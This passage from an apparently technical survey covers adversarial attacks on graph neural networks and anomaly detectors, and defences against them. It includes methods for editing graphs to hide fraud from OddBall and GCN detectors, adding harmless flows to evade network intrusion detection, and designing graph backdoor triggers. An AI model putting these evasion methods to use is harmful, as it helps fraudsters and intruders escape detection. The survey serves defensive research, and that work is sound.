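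To tell whether an altered item changes a prediction, we can compare it with the original. An unaltered item needs an artificial comparison, such as the same graph with the item removed. Adversarial perturbations occupy only the part of the bottom row where the alteration changes a prediction and the attacker chose it for that purpose.

### Two histories of the same graph

Suppose the nodes are researchers, the edges are joint papers and the class is a researcher's field. In one case, $v$ writes a paper with $m$, who works in the other field and has the value −1. In another case, there is no such paper, and an attacker inserts the edge into the database. Both cases result in the same adjacency matrix $A$ and features $X$, and the score of $v$ is −0.125 in both.

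A detector that takes only $A$ and $X$ as input must give the same output for both. If it raises an alarm, it is wrong about the honest history, and if it doesn't, it is wrong about the attack. Making the detector random does not help, because if it raises an alarm with probability $p$, it is wrong about the honest history with probability $p$ and about the attack with probability $1-p$. These error probabilities add up to 1, so the detector does no better than a coin toss.

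The graph also does not always show which edge the attack added. After the attack, $v$ has two neighbours with the value −1. If these have the same features and equivalent connections, swapping them leaves the graph unchanged, so no calculation on the graph can rank one edge as more suspicious.

The argument covers pairs of histories that end in the same graph. It does not show that detectors fail in general, because attacks may often produce graphs that honest activity rarely produces. How much this helps depends on two ratios:

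$$\frac{P(\text{attack} \mid G)}{P(\text{honest} \mid G)} = \frac{P(G \mid \text{attack})}{P(G \mid \text{honest})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{honest})}.$$

Suppose a pattern of edges occurs at 40% of attacked nodes and 2% of honest ones, so the ratio of the two rates is 20. If attackers have altered one node in ten, the odds that a node with this pattern was attacked are $20/9$, a probability of 69%. If they have altered one node in a thousand, the odds are $20/999$, a probability of 2%. Researchers who run an attack know its frequency because they set it, but an owner usually does not. At a probability of 2%, flagging every node with the pattern produces about 50 false alarms for every attack found. Akoglu and colleagues point out that a company can lose an honest customer's loyalty by wrongly flagging them.

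Knowing the true frequency would therefore improve the owner's decisions on average, but the owner would still need information from outside the graph to tell apart two nodes with the same pattern.

### Timestamps and earlier snapshots

Timestamps can reveal an anomaly that the graph alone does not contain. For example, 237 citations are unremarkable for a ten-year-old article but suspicious for one published three months ago. Edge dates would also distinguish between $v$'s two −1 neighbours, since the added edge is newer, but they would not show whether $v$ and $m$ wrote a paper together.

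Subtracting an earlier snapshot's adjacency matrix from the current one shows every change between them, and tests of unnoticeability make this comparison. But citation and payment networks constantly gain legitimate edges, so the difference includes those too. Some altered items also have no clean earlier version. *Sneaked references* (2023), the first report of false references being added to article metadata, found that they entered when the publisher registered the article. The false and genuine references therefore share a date, and the oldest snapshot of the record already contains both.

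With either kind of evidence, the detector's input is a sequence of graphs instead of a single graph. The argument about identical graphs then applies to identical sequences. For example, if $v$ and $m$ could have published together in March, an attacker can insert the edge between them in March.

### Checking the record against its source

Provenance records, which document where an entry came from, can help distinguish a false entry from a genuine but unusual one. If the two researchers did write a paper together, for example, the paper itself is evidence of it. Besançon and colleagues took this approach when they compared registered references with the articles' PDF files in two ways. The first method extracts the reference list from the PDF, finds its last entry in the registered list and counts everything after that entry as false. The second searches the full text for each registered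 reference and counts it as false if no passage reaches a similarity of 60 out of 100. The methods disagreed on 233 of 3,186 articles, but their totals, 80,205 and 80,909 false references, differ by less than 1%.

Such close agreement took care because the software that extracts reference lists sometimes skips genuine entries and occasionally invents one, for example by reading an author's biography as a reference. A simpler check that only compares the lengths of the two lists reported 84,270 false references in a set where the more careful method found 78,736, and it was off by 465 for one article. Even the more careful method needed an extra rule that only references to the journal itself could be false. Without it, the method would have flagged up to 2,032 other references. That rule came from studying this case and may not suit another. The check also requires two records to compare,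 and of the journal's 4,077 articles, 855 had no registered references and 36 had no PDF. It would not detect false references that the publisher had also put into the PDF.

More fundamentally, checking provenance can only reveal false records. A fraudster who sends real money to an honest account creates a true edge that matches every document. The "original" in this case is the graph that would have existed if the fraudster had not been trying to mislead a model, rather than an earlier or more accurate record, so nobody has a copy of it.

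### Measuring an edge's influence

An owner can also test an edge by removing it and running the model again. Removing the edge between $v$ and $m$ raises the score of $v$ from −0.125 to 0.167, so the edge decides the prediction. This result is the same in both histories, because it depends only on the graph and the model. Removing $v$'s original edge to a −1 node has the same effect. An edge's effect is harder to measure when the training data is poisoned. The edge that the poisoning attacker added at the labelled node $q$ moved the threshold and so changed the prediction for $v$, while $q$ itself stayed in its class. The owner would have to retrain the model without that edge to detect its effect on $v$.

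An edge's influence on a model's predictions helps the model's owner decide whether to check that edge against its source. If an edge changes no prediction, its origin matters less to the owner, though it may matter a great deal to people who use the same data for other purposes.

### Cases that strain the distinction

If $v$ and $m$ really did publish together, the edge is not an adversarial perturbation, even though it has the same effect as one. Deleting it would restore the old prediction but remove a true record from the graph. The old prediction might also be wrong, because the joint paper could be a sign that $v$ has changed fields. If $v$ hasn't, the model has made an ordinary mistake. Training that makes a model less sensitive to single edges could prevent both this mistake and the attack, so someone who cares only about accuracy may not need to know whether the edge is genuine.

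A data-entry error does change the record, but nobody chooses it for its effect. Such errors can outnumber deliberate changes. In the three journals that *Sneaked references* examined, at least 9% of the references were false additions, while the citation database had failed to index at least 56% of the references listed in the articles. Such a loss can do the same harm as an attacker's deletion. If the database drops the edge between $v$ and its +1 neighbour, the score of $v$ falls to −0.25. Comparing the record with its source would reveal the missing edge but not whether someone removed it on purpose. Evidence of purpose comes from a pattern over many changes, which a single wrong edge cannot show. In every case that Besançon and colleagues inspected, the false references cited the same journal and stood at the end of the registered list, a pattern that a random fault is unlikely to produce.

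Researchers usually plant anomalies in a benchmark graph by connecting random nodes into cliques and copying features between nodes. Like an attack, this alters an original graph, but it has no target model. The method doesn't depend on a classifier's predictions, so any prediction it changes is a side effect. Researchers also want the planted anomalies to be unusual, whereas attackers usually want their changes to look normal. A detector's success on planted anomalies is therefore weak evidence that it would find an attack.

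Fraud does not require altering the graph, since a fraudster's payments can all be real and accurately recorded. The fraudster need not stand out either. *BOND* leaves out three well-known fraud datasets, partly because their fraudulent nodes show little sign of being structural outliers. In such cases, a provenance check or an unsupervised detector would have little evidence to use. A supervised model might still recognise the nodes from earlier examples of fraud, and if it fails, that is a classification error and not an attack on the model.

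The hardest case is a fraudster who initially stands out but adds or removes enough connections to blend in, so the alteration removes the anomaly.

### Editing a graph to lower an anomaly score

Akoglu and colleagues argued in 2014 that a fraudster can easily fake a login time or a location, but would find it hard to blend into a network without seeing all of it, which fraudsters can't do. In *BinarizedAttack* (2021), Zhu, Lai and colleagues asked how far an attacker who sees the whole network could get.

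Their main target was OddBall, an older detector that uses no neural network and no features. For each node $i$, it looks at the egonet, which consists of the node, its neighbours and all edges among them. In the version that Zhu and colleagues attack, $N_i$ is the number of neighbours and $E_i$ is the number of edges in the egonet. In many networks $E_i$ grows roughly as a power of $N_i$, so OddBall fits a straight line to the logarithms and obtains an expected number of edges, $\hat{E}_i = e^{\beta_0} N_i^{\beta_1}$. The anomaly score is

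$$S_i = \frac{\max(E_i, \hat{E}_i)}{\min(E_i, \hat{E}_i)} \, \ln\big(|E_i - \hat{E}_i| + 1\big).$$

Suppose that $\hat{E}_i = N_i^{1.3}$, so a node with 10 neighbours should have about 20 edges in its egonet. If none of the neighbours are connected to each other, the egonet is a star with 10 edges and the score is 4.8. If they are all connected, it is a clique with 55 edges and the score is 9.9. The score of the node at the centre of the star can be lowered by adding one edge from it to a node that is already connected to eight of its neighbours. The centre then has 11 neighbours and its egonet has 19 edges, against an expected 22.6, which gives a score of 1.8.

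OddBall fits its line to the same graph that the attacker edits, so this is a poisoning attack. For a set of targets $T$ and a budget of $B$ edges, Zhu and colleagues write it as

$$\min_A \sum_{i \in T} S_i(A) \quad \text{with} \quad (\beta_0, \beta_1) = \text{Regression}(A) \quad \text{and} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A_0 - A \rVert_1 \le B,$$

where $A_0$ is the true graph and $A$ is the one the defender receives. There is a formula for the best-fitting line, so the attacker can insert it into the objective and does not have to differentiate through a training run as Metattack does.

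Edges are either present or absent, so the attack still cannot adjust them directly by gradient. BinarizedAttack keeps a number between 0 and 1 for every pair of nodes and rounds it to decide whether to flip the pair. It computes the targets' scores from the rounded decisions, so the scored graph always has whole edges, and then uses the gradient to adjust the unrounded numbers. During the search, a penalty on the sum of the unrounded numbers replaces the budget. The search can therefore run for more than $B$ steps and revise earlier choices, which a greedy search cannot do.

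Zhu and colleagues tested the attack on two synthetic graphs and on samples of about 1,000 nodes from three real networks. They drew the targets from the 50 nodes with the highest scores. The attack reduced the targets' total score by up to 90%. The edits amounted to less than 2% of the edges for 10 targets and less than 5% for 30, or about four to nine edits per target in the real networks. In three examples from a network of Wikipedia votes, the score fell from 6.05 to 0.69 when the attacker only added edges, from 8.4 to 0.29 when the attacker only deleted them, and from 5.34 to 0.42 when the attacker did both. Afterwards the egonets had ordinary density. OddBall's low scores were accurate for the altered graph, because these nodes were no longer anomalies of the kind it measures.

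The edits left some trace in the graph as a whole. Zhu and colleagues compared $N$ and $E$ before and after the attack. At the 1% significance level they used, $E$ differed significantly in only one of 15 experiments and $N$ in none. At the more common 5% level, $E$ would have differed significantly in 10 of the 15. The test compares only averages, and it requires the clean graph.

The same altered graphs also affected two other detectors, GAL and ReFeX, which learn from labelled nodes. The probability they assigned to a target being anomalous fell by about a quarter for GAL and by 33% to 56% for ReFeX at the largest budgets. This was not a fully independent test, because the labels came from OddBall's scores. The paper also does not report how many targets dropped below the detection threshold. Replacing OddBall's regression with two methods that are less sensitive to outliers weakened the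 attack only slightly.

The experiments do not refute the 2014 objection, because they assume that the attacker knows the whole graph and can edit any edge. But OddBall examines only a node's immediate surroundings, which a fraudster can often see. In the single-edge example, the fraudster needs to know which of a dozen people know each other and roughly what density is normal.

The study also leaves open whether the attacker falsifies the record of the relationships or changes the relationships themselves. In the formal model, the defender builds the graph by asking which pairs of nodes have an edge, and the attacker falsifies some of the answers. Checking the answers against a second source could expose the false ones. In the paper's motivating example, however, a person really adds and drops friends, so every answer is true.

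### From one detector to a family of them

In a follow-up, Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *From Bi-Level to One-Level*, extended the attack to supervised detectors based on GCNs. Training a GCN has no closed-form solution, so they attack a surrogate, the linearised two-layer GCN familiar from Nettack, and replace its usual training with a weighted regression. The surrogate's weights are then

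$$W^* = \big((\tilde{A}^2 X)^\top D\, \tilde{A}^2 X + \xi I\big)^{-1} (\tilde{A}^2 X)^\top D\, Y,$$

where $\tilde{A}$ is here the normalised adjacency matrix, $Y$ holds the labels, $D$ gives the rare anomalies more weight and $\xi$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. The attacker again has a formula in place of a training run. The aim is different this time, since the attacker wants to make the detector worse overall and not to hide particular nodes.

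The edits also worked against six detectors that the attacker had not used to plan them. Some of these have practical uses, such as FdGars, which detects fraudulent app reviews, and GEM, which detects malicious accounts at the payment service Alipay. The table gives their AUC on Cora / Citeseer for different shares of altered edges.

| Detector | No attack | 7–10% of edges | 20–25% of edges |
|---|---|---|---|
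| GCN with reweighted classes | 0.72 / 0.79 | 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.54 / 0.59 |
| GAT with reweighted classes | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.56 / 0.63 |
| FdGars | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.48 / 0.52 |
| GEM | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.49 / 0.67 |
| Player2vec | 0.67 / 0.64 | 0.58 / 0.57 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| GraphSMOTE | 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.63 / 0.66 |

Several detectors end up with an AUC close to 0.5, the level of random guessing, but only after the attacker has altered a fifth to a quarter of the edges, which means more than 1,100 edits on Cora. When the attacker altered up to 1% of the edges, no AUC fell by more than 0.07. The large attack also shifted the average degree significantly on Citeseer, but not on Cora. However, an attacker who deletes as many edges as he adds will always pass a test of the average degree.

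The anomalies in these experiments were cliques that the researchers had planted. The attacked graphs therefore contain both these cliques and the attacker's changes, which are meant to keep the detector from finding them. If the attacker deletes edges inside a clique, its members are still labeled "anomalous" even though they have lost the structure that made them anomalous. Part of the fall in AUC could then come from labels that no longer fit the graph. Zhu and colleagues do not separate this effect from errors by the detector.

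Other attackers leave existing edges unchanged. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (2024) simulates groups that inject new nodes to make their members look benign, using data on spam reviews, fake news and medical insurance fraud. Its method, MonTi, generates the features and edges of all the injected nodes together and decides how many edges each should get. The paper reports that MonTi outperforms earlier injection attacks on five real graphs. In *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025), the attacker alters sensor readings instead of edges, and can change how one sensor is classified by altering the readings of others.

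### When more traffic gives an intruder away

An intrusion detection system looks for malicious activity in a computer network's traffic. A common design represents the traffic as a graph in which the nodes are network addresses and each edge is a flow, a summary of one communication with statistics such as its duration and number of bytes. In *Problem space structural adversarial attacks for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Venturi, Stabili and Marchetti (2024) worked out which changes an intruder could actually make to such a graph. They found GNN-based detectors fairly robust to changes in flow statistics but vulnerable to changes in the graph's structure.

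Galli, Venturi and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*, tested three such attacks on E-GraphSAGE, a GNN detector that classifies each network flow and uses a separate model for each of 13 threats. The intruder controls a few machines inside the network but cannot edit the graph directly, see the detector's predictions or touch its training data, and so can only generate real traffic. The compromised machines can send harmless flows to random machines, send malicious flows to random machines, or bring new machines into the network.

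Adding harmless flows reduced detection the most in nearly all cases. For a botnet called Menti, the detector found every malicious flow in the test data without the attack, but on average only 2.7% once the infected machines also sent up to 20 harmless flows. When the intruder added malicious flows instead, detection fell at first but often rose again as more were added, because a large number of malicious flows forms a pattern that the detector recognises more easily. Adding new machines made a difference only when there were more than 100.

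The finding that larger attacks are easier to detect thus applies to only one of the three, the one whose added edges resemble what the detector was trained to detect. Adding more harmless flows does not create that pattern, because they resemble ordinary traffic. In both cases the flows are real, so checking them against the network's logs would not show them to be false.

Galli and colleagues also trained a hardened version of the detector. After 100 rounds of training on the clean graph, they added copies of harmless flows with the endpoints moved to machines with few connections, and trained for another 100 rounds. Average detection of Menti under the harmless-flow attack rose from 2.7% to 92.6%, and performance on clean data stayed about the same. The hardened model learned to recognise malicious flows despite the added ones, which is enough for a network's defender, but it did not learn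 to tell added flows from original ones. For the attacked graphs, the study reports the share of malicious flows found but not the number of false alarms. The attacks also closely resemble the training examples, and the simulated intruder does not know about the defence.

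## Detecting adversarial edges

An owner who suspects an attack on a graph may want to know which edges are false, or may only want correct predictions. A detector helps find false edges by giving every edge a suspicion score, and researchers can compare these scores with the edges they planted. Defences aim for correct predictions, and researchers usually judge them by a GNN's accuracy on an attacked graph. *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) sorts defences into three groups: preprocessing, which cleans the graph before training; adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data; and robust model design. Only preprocessing requires deciding which edges to remove.

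A classifier that ignores all edges withstands every edge attack but can't locate the edges an attacker added. Finding these edges is useful even when the classifier withstands the attack, because they can help identify the user who added them, as Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022) point out in *EDoG*.

### Filtering by similarity

Huijun Wu and colleagues proposed the best-known filter, GCN-Jaccard, in 2019. For each edge it computes the Jaccard similarity of the two end nodes,

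$$J(u,v) = \frac{|S_u \cap S_v|}{|S_u \cup S_v|},$$

where $S_u$ is the set of features present at node $u$. It deletes edges whose similarity falls below a threshold and trains an ordinary GCN on what remains. If a paper with 10 words cites one with 12 words and they share four, the similarity is $4/18 = 0.22$. If they share none, it is 0 and the edge goes.

The filter relies on adversarial edges joining unlike nodes and genuine edges seldom doing so. Attacks on homophilous graphs mostly fit this pattern, since Metattack and the attacks by Fang and colleagues chiefly connect nodes of different classes. False alarms occur when genuine edges also join unlike nodes. In the small averaging model, suppose the filter deletes every edge between nodes of opposite sign. After the evasion attack, $v$ has one neighbour at +1 and two at −1, and the filter deletes both edges to −1 nodes. The score of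 $v$ rises from −0.125 to $(0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75$, so the prediction is right again, but one of the two deleted edges was genuine. The filter also deletes all three edges of the unaltered node $r$, whose score becomes −1. If $r$ belongs to the negative class, this corrects a second error, although an attacker had added only one of the five deleted edges.

GNNGuard, which Zhang and Zitnik introduced in 2020, reduces the weight of edges between nodes with dissimilar representations. Suppose that it gives $v$'s two edges to −1 nodes a weight of 0.2 each and leaves the rest at 1. The score of $v$ is then

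$$\frac{0.5 + 1 - 0.2 - 0.2}{1 + 1 + 0.2 + 0.2} = 0.458.$$

The prediction is again correct. An owner could use the weights as suspicion scores, but the added edge and the genuine one have the same weight.

### Graphs with low homophily

If every genuine edge in a graph joins unlike nodes, a similarity filter deletes them all but keeps an edge that an attacker adds between similar nodes. In *β-GNN*, Aslan, Wiesner and colleagues (2025) tested GCN-Jaccard on two homophilous and two heterophilous graphs. The table shows percentage accuracy on each clean graph and after Metattack altered 20% of its edges. The last column shows the accuracy of a network that uses only node features.

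| Graph (homophily) | GCN, clean / attacked | GCN-Jaccard, clean / attacked | Features only, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (0.80) | 83.6 / 58.7 | 80.7 / 74.1 | 62.3 |
| Pubmed (0.80) | 87.1 / 77.2 | 87.1 / 78.1 | 84.4 |
| Chameleon (0.23) | 67.4 / 51.5 | 54.5 / 48.0 | 48.5 |
| Squirrel (0.22) | 58.4 / 42.7 | 35.8 / 34.3 | 33.7 |

On Cora the filter recovers 15 percentage points. On Chameleon and Squirrel it does worse than an undefended GCN even when the GCN is under attack and the filter is too. On Squirrel it costs 23 points before anyone has attacked, and the result is barely better than using no edges at all. Part of this loss may come from a repair to the code. The original program failed with a division by zero on these two graphs, so Aslan and colleagues set the similarity to zero wherever it could not be computed, which presumably marks those edges for deletion. (The 2026 benchmark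 in which GNNGuard removed every edge of Chameleon points the same way.)

Similarity-based detection can also fail when nodes have no features to compare, as in the network of political blogs, which lacks text features. In *Robust Graph Learning Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks via Prior-Free Diffusion-Based Structure Purification*, a plain GCN averaged 82% accuracy on this network under three untargeted attacks. The similarity-based defenses GCN-Jaccard and GNNGuard averaged about 50%, no better than guessing between the two political camps.

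In *GJDNet*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured feature similarity on attacked graphs, including both graphs where most edges join similar nodes and graphs where most join dissimilar ones. They concluded that attacks tend to add edges that go against the local pattern. Their filter therefore looks for neighbours that are unusually similar or dissimilar to a node. For each node, it compares the mean and median of the similarities to all neighbours. If the mean is lower, a few very dissimilar neighbours are pulling it down, so the filter uses the median as the reference value. Otherwise it uses the mean. It then drops neighbours whose similarity differs from the reference by more than a tolerance.

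Suppose the tolerance is 0.3. If a node's neighbours have similarities of 0.8, 0.75, 0.7 and 0.1, the mean is 0.59 and the median is 0.725. The filter drops the last neighbour because its similarity is more than 0.3 from both. If the similarities are 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.8, the mean is 0.275 and the median is 0.125, so the filter drops the neighbour that most resembles the node. GCN-Jaccard would have kept that neighbour and might have dropped the other three.

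This is anomaly detection within a neighbourhood, so it still raises false alarms on legitimate but unusual edges. Cui and colleagues also switch the filter off for nodes with very few edges, where it could leave no neighbours to average. An attacker can change the predicted class of those nodes with the fewest edits. Cui and colleagues report that GJDNet was more accurate than every method they compared it with on four heterophilous graphs, but they judge it by classification accuracy, not by how many added edges the filter drops.

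### Predicting and generating edges

A link predictor estimates how likely two nodes are to have an edge, so an existing edge with a low estimate is suspicious. EDoG's link predictor uses five standard quantities for each pair of nodes, including the number of common neighbours, the distance between the nodes and the similarity of their features. It adds a sixth, computed by a GCN, and combines all six in a logistic regression. Existing edges are the positive training examples, and unconnected pairs are the negative ones.

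The adversarial edges are among the positive examples, so the method assumes they are too few to influence what the model learns. Xu and colleagues describe how this assumption fails. If a node has three neighbours in one class and an attacker connects it to one node in another class, the new edge looks odd. If the attacker adds three such edges, each makes the other two look normal.

Xu and colleagues trained EDoG's second component, a generative model, on the subgraphs within two steps of each node. An added edge appears in few of these subgraphs. If a random subgraph contains any given added edge with probability $p$, it contains at least one of $k$ added edges with probability at most $kp$. They found that over 99% of the subgraphs were free of adversarial edges when the attacker had added one edge, and over 90% were in the larger attacks.

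The generator starts from a subgraph's nodes without any edges and puts the edges back one at a time in random order. At each step, a GCN scores how likely each unconnected pair of nodes is to receive the next edge. An edge's average score over all steps and subgraphs shows how well it fits the patterns in the rest of the graph, and a low average makes it suspicious. In one version, the link predictor first removes the most suspicious half of all edges so that the generator trains on cleaner data, although even the largest attack adds only 5%.

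The third component looks for outlying edges. It labels all nodes with a GNN's predictions and describes each edge by the mix of classes around its two end nodes and by how central those nodes are. A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the bulk of the data, then scores how far each edge lies from the rest. This component assumes that genuine neighbourhoods are mostly of one class, so it would work poorly on a heterophilous graph and would flag genuine edges of a researcher who works in two fields.

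EDoG averages the generator's scores with and without the link predictor's filter. If the degrees of an edge's two end nodes sum to more than six, it also includes the outlier score in the average.

### Few edges or many

Xu and colleagues tested EDoG on Cora, Citeseer and Rule, a company's private graph of 719 transaction rules, against four types of attack that add edges. A single-edge attack adds one edge. A direct attack adds edges at the target node, up to the number it already has. An indirect attack has the same limit but adds no edges at the target. Metattack increases the number of edges in the graph by up to 5%. The table gives the AUC for detection without knowledge of the attack. The figures for single datasets are averages over the paper's degree groups. The Katz index, a much simpler baseline, counts all walks between two nodes and gives short ones more weight.

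| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Rule | Average | Katz index, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-edge | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Direct | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Indirect | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Metattack | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

EDoG's average AUC exceeds 0.8 for only two of the four attacks, although the abstract claims this for all four. Without the private graph, which nobody else can check, only the average for the single-edge attack would stay above 0.8, and only just. On Citeseer, EDoG barely beats chance against Metattack. The samples are also small, with ten targets per dataset for the single-edge attack and six for the indirect one.

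The paper claims that an attacker faces a trade-off. A few added edges do not stand out as outliers, but they leave the generator's training data nearly clean, so the generator can assign them a low probability. Adding many edges contaminates the training data and makes the added edges reinforce one another, but it gives the target a conspicuous mix of neighbours. The results for direct attacks on Citeseer, again measured by AUC, show both effects.

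| Degree of the attacked node | Link prediction | Generator | Outliers | EDoG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| 6–10 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 11–15 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Above 15 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.62 |

EDoG's outlier component has an AUC above 0.9 on all three datasets when the attacked node has more than ten edges. For low-degree targets on Citeseer, its AUC is below 0.5, so added edges usually look less suspicious than genuine ones. Its AUC is only 0.21 to 0.45 against indirect attacks on Cora and Citeseer. A defender who knew the type of attack could pick the right component, but EDoG has to average them and does worse than the best one in every reported comparison.

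The budget in these attacks equals the target's degree, so the number of added edges rises with the degree, and the experiment cannot show which of the two makes the edges conspicuous. An attacker also doesn't have to spend the whole budget. In the small model, the predicted class of $v$ flips after a single edit, and its genuine neighbours already belong to two classes, so neither side of the trade-off protects it much.

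Xu and colleagues also added between 1 and 16 random edges to Cora and Citeseer to test whether EDoG would flag them. On their measure, 50% means that a detector treats random edges like genuine ones, and lower values mean that it rates them as more suspicious. EDoG averaged 29% on Cora and 34% on Citeseer. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience to random edges, and the Katz index did score worse, between 2% and 20%. But EDoG scored below 50% in nine of ten cases, so it largely reacts to edges that do not fit the graph, whether or not anyone chose them to mislead a model.

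### What a flagged edge is worth

Suppose a graph has 10,000 edges, of which an attacker added 100. A detector catches 90% of the added edges and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It flags 90 adversarial edges and 495 genuine ones, so only 15% of the flagged edges are adversarial. For half of them to be adversarial, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.9%.

Whether 15% is good enough depends on how the owner uses the flagged edges. Checking all 585 against their sources would uncover 90 false ones, compared with about six among 585 edges chosen at random. Deleting all 585 would remove more than five genuine edges for every false one. This may not hurt accuracy in a strongly homophilous graph, so GCN-Jaccard can succeed as a defence despite many false alarms. Blocking the users behind the flagged edges would mostly punish honest people.

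The ratio gets worse when adversarial edges are rarer. For example, EDoG has an AUC of 0.91 against single-edge attacks on Cora, so on average it ranks about 470 of the 5,429 genuine edges as more suspicious than the added one.

### Purification and pruning since 2025

Recent work more often tries to repair the graph than to list its false edges. *Robust Graph Learning Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks via Prior-Free Diffusion-Based Structure Purification* presents DiffSP, which trains a diffusion model to restore clean graphs after random noise has scrambled their edges. Given an attacked graph, DiffSP adds noise to obscure the attacker's changes, then removes the noise step by step, which should produce a graph like those in the training data. Because it needs clean training graphs, DiffSP works better against evasion than poisoning.

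Too much noise would also destroy genuine structure, so DiffSP treats suspicious edges more heavily. It rates each node $i$ by

$$\Gamma_i = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \ln \frac{r_j}{r_k}\right)^{-1},$$

where $r_j$ is the distance to the node's $j$-th nearest neighbour in the GNN's last hidden layer. With $k = 3$ and distances of 1, 2 and 4, the rating is 1.4. With distances of 3, 3.5 and 4 it is 7.1, because the node has no close neighbours and all three are about equally far away. An edge's suspicion is the product of its two nodes' ratings.

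This product is a detection score, and the researchers could have compared it with the list of edges they added, but they report accuracy instead. Under three targeted attacks on Cora, DiffSP averaged 76.6%, against 57.1% for a plain GCN. On Photo, a network of items that people buy together, it did slightly worse than the plain GCN when the added edges were random or came from DICE. The researchers attribute this to many such edges being plausible and misleading the purifier.

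Wang (2025), in *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses*, ranks edges by a spectral score and removes the top 20%. The score is high when two connected nodes end up far apart in a trained GNN's representation. On Citeseer, pruning lowered a GCN's accuracy on clean data from 68.4% to 66.2%. Under the strongest attack, the GCN reached 66.2% on the original graph and 66.3% on the pruned one. The paper describes this as improved robustness because accuracy on the pruned graph hardly changed, but that accuracy started lower and ended at about the same level as on the original graph. The experiment cannot show whether pruning finds adversarial edges, since Wang added those edges after pruning.

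Aslan and colleagues make no attempt to find single edges. Their model β-GNN combines the predictions of a GNN and a network that uses only features:

$$\hat{y} = \beta\,\hat{y}_{\text{GNN}} + (1-\beta)\,\hat{y}_{\text{features}}.$$

Training sets the weight $\beta$, and a low value suggests that the edges have become unreliable. To notice a drop, the owner would need to know the usual value for the clean graph. In most of the tests, $\beta$ differed between clean and attacked graphs. With a graph attention network on Pubmed under Nettack, $\beta$ did not clearly separate the two, but the combination still raised accuracy from 71.7% to 84.3%.

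### Attackers who know the detector

All these results depend on what the attacker knows. To get past GCN-Jaccard, an attacker only has to discard candidate edges whose similarity falls below the threshold. A 10-word paper and a 15-word paper from another field that share one word have a similarity of $1/24 = 0.042$, so any threshold below this lets the edge through. Raising the threshold blocks more adversarial edges but also deletes more genuine ones. Chen and colleagues' injection attack with a homophily term applies the same idea to continuous features.

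Mujkanovic and colleagues tested popular defences against such adaptive attacks in 2022. According to Wu and colleagues, most of the defences did little or no better than an undefended model. The defences' earlier success had therefore depended largely on facing attacks that were not designed to counter them.

Xu and colleagues tested EDoG against an adaptive attacker, who runs EDoG on the clean graph and then adds only edges from the quarter of node pairs it rates least suspicious. For single-edge attacks, this restriction lowered the share that made the GNN misclassify the target from 47.5% to 7.0% on Cora, from 46.3% to 21.7% on Citeseer and from 24.6% to 14.6% on Rule. EDoG does seem to hinder this attacker, since the edges it rates least suspicious are often harmless to the GNN. But Xu and colleagues do not report how well EDoG detects the edges that the attacker adds, and its scores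 change once those edges are in the graph. The attacker also follows a fixed rule and never optimises an edge against both the GNN and the detector.

LEO, the edge scorer used in HideNSeek, was tested against an attacker who could choose the order in which to add prepared edges. DiffSP, GJDNet, β-GNN and Wang's pruning were tested with attacks that did not take the defence into account. Some of the graphs that Aslan and colleagues used had been attacked for earlier studies, before β-GNN existed.

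## Detecting backdoor triggers

The owner of a backdoored model can look for triggers in the training graph and again at test time, when the attacker attaches new ones. Zhang and Dai (2024), in *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, did both when they tested DOMINANT, the detector that flags nodes it reconstructs badly, against three attacks on Pubmed. Each attack attached triggers of up to three nodes to 40 nodes of the training graph. Zhang and Dai trained DOMINANT on the poisoned graph, deleted the 3% of nodes with the highest reconstruction errors and trained a GCN on the rest. At test time they deleted every node whose error exceeded the same threshold.

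The attack success rate fell from 86.6% to 0% for GTA, which generates a trigger for each input, and from 92.3% to 0% for UGBA, which also makes its triggers similar to the nodes they attach to. It fell only from 32.0% to 31.7% for SBA, which uses random triggers. Clean accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

Still, most of the nodes that DOMINANT deleted were unaltered. It removed about 477 of the training graph's roughly 15,900 nodes. At most 160 of those can have been trigger nodes or nodes with a trigger attached, which leaves about 317 or more that were unaltered. Losing them does little harm to a classifier trained on Pubmed, but the mistake would be more serious if the nodes represented accounts and a company blocked them.

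### Why effective triggers became anomalies

Zhang and Dai argue that a model learns to connect a class with an outlying pattern more easily than with an ordinary one. A trigger generator optimised only for attack success will therefore come to produce outliers.

In the small averaging model with the extra feature $z$, an attacker can greatly strengthen the trigger by giving it a more extreme value. Suppose the trigger node has $z = c$ instead of $z = 1$. The mean of $z$ at $v$ is then $c/4$. One training step on a similar poisoned node changes the weight $w$ in proportion to $c/4$, and the trigger's effect on $v$'s score is $w \cdot c/4$. The effect after one step is therefore proportional to $c^2$, so a trigger with $z = 10$ has a hundred times the effect of one with $z = 1$. A detector that has learned to expect $z = 0$ also makes ten times the error on the trigger with $z = 10$.

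UGBA's similarity penalty does not prevent this, because cosine similarity compares only the directions of two feature vectors. The vectors (1, 2) and (10, 20) have a similarity of 1 although one is ten times as long. SBA takes its trigger features from real nodes, or draws them at random with the same mean and variance, so its triggers look ordinary but the model learns little from them.

### Triggers that pass as normal

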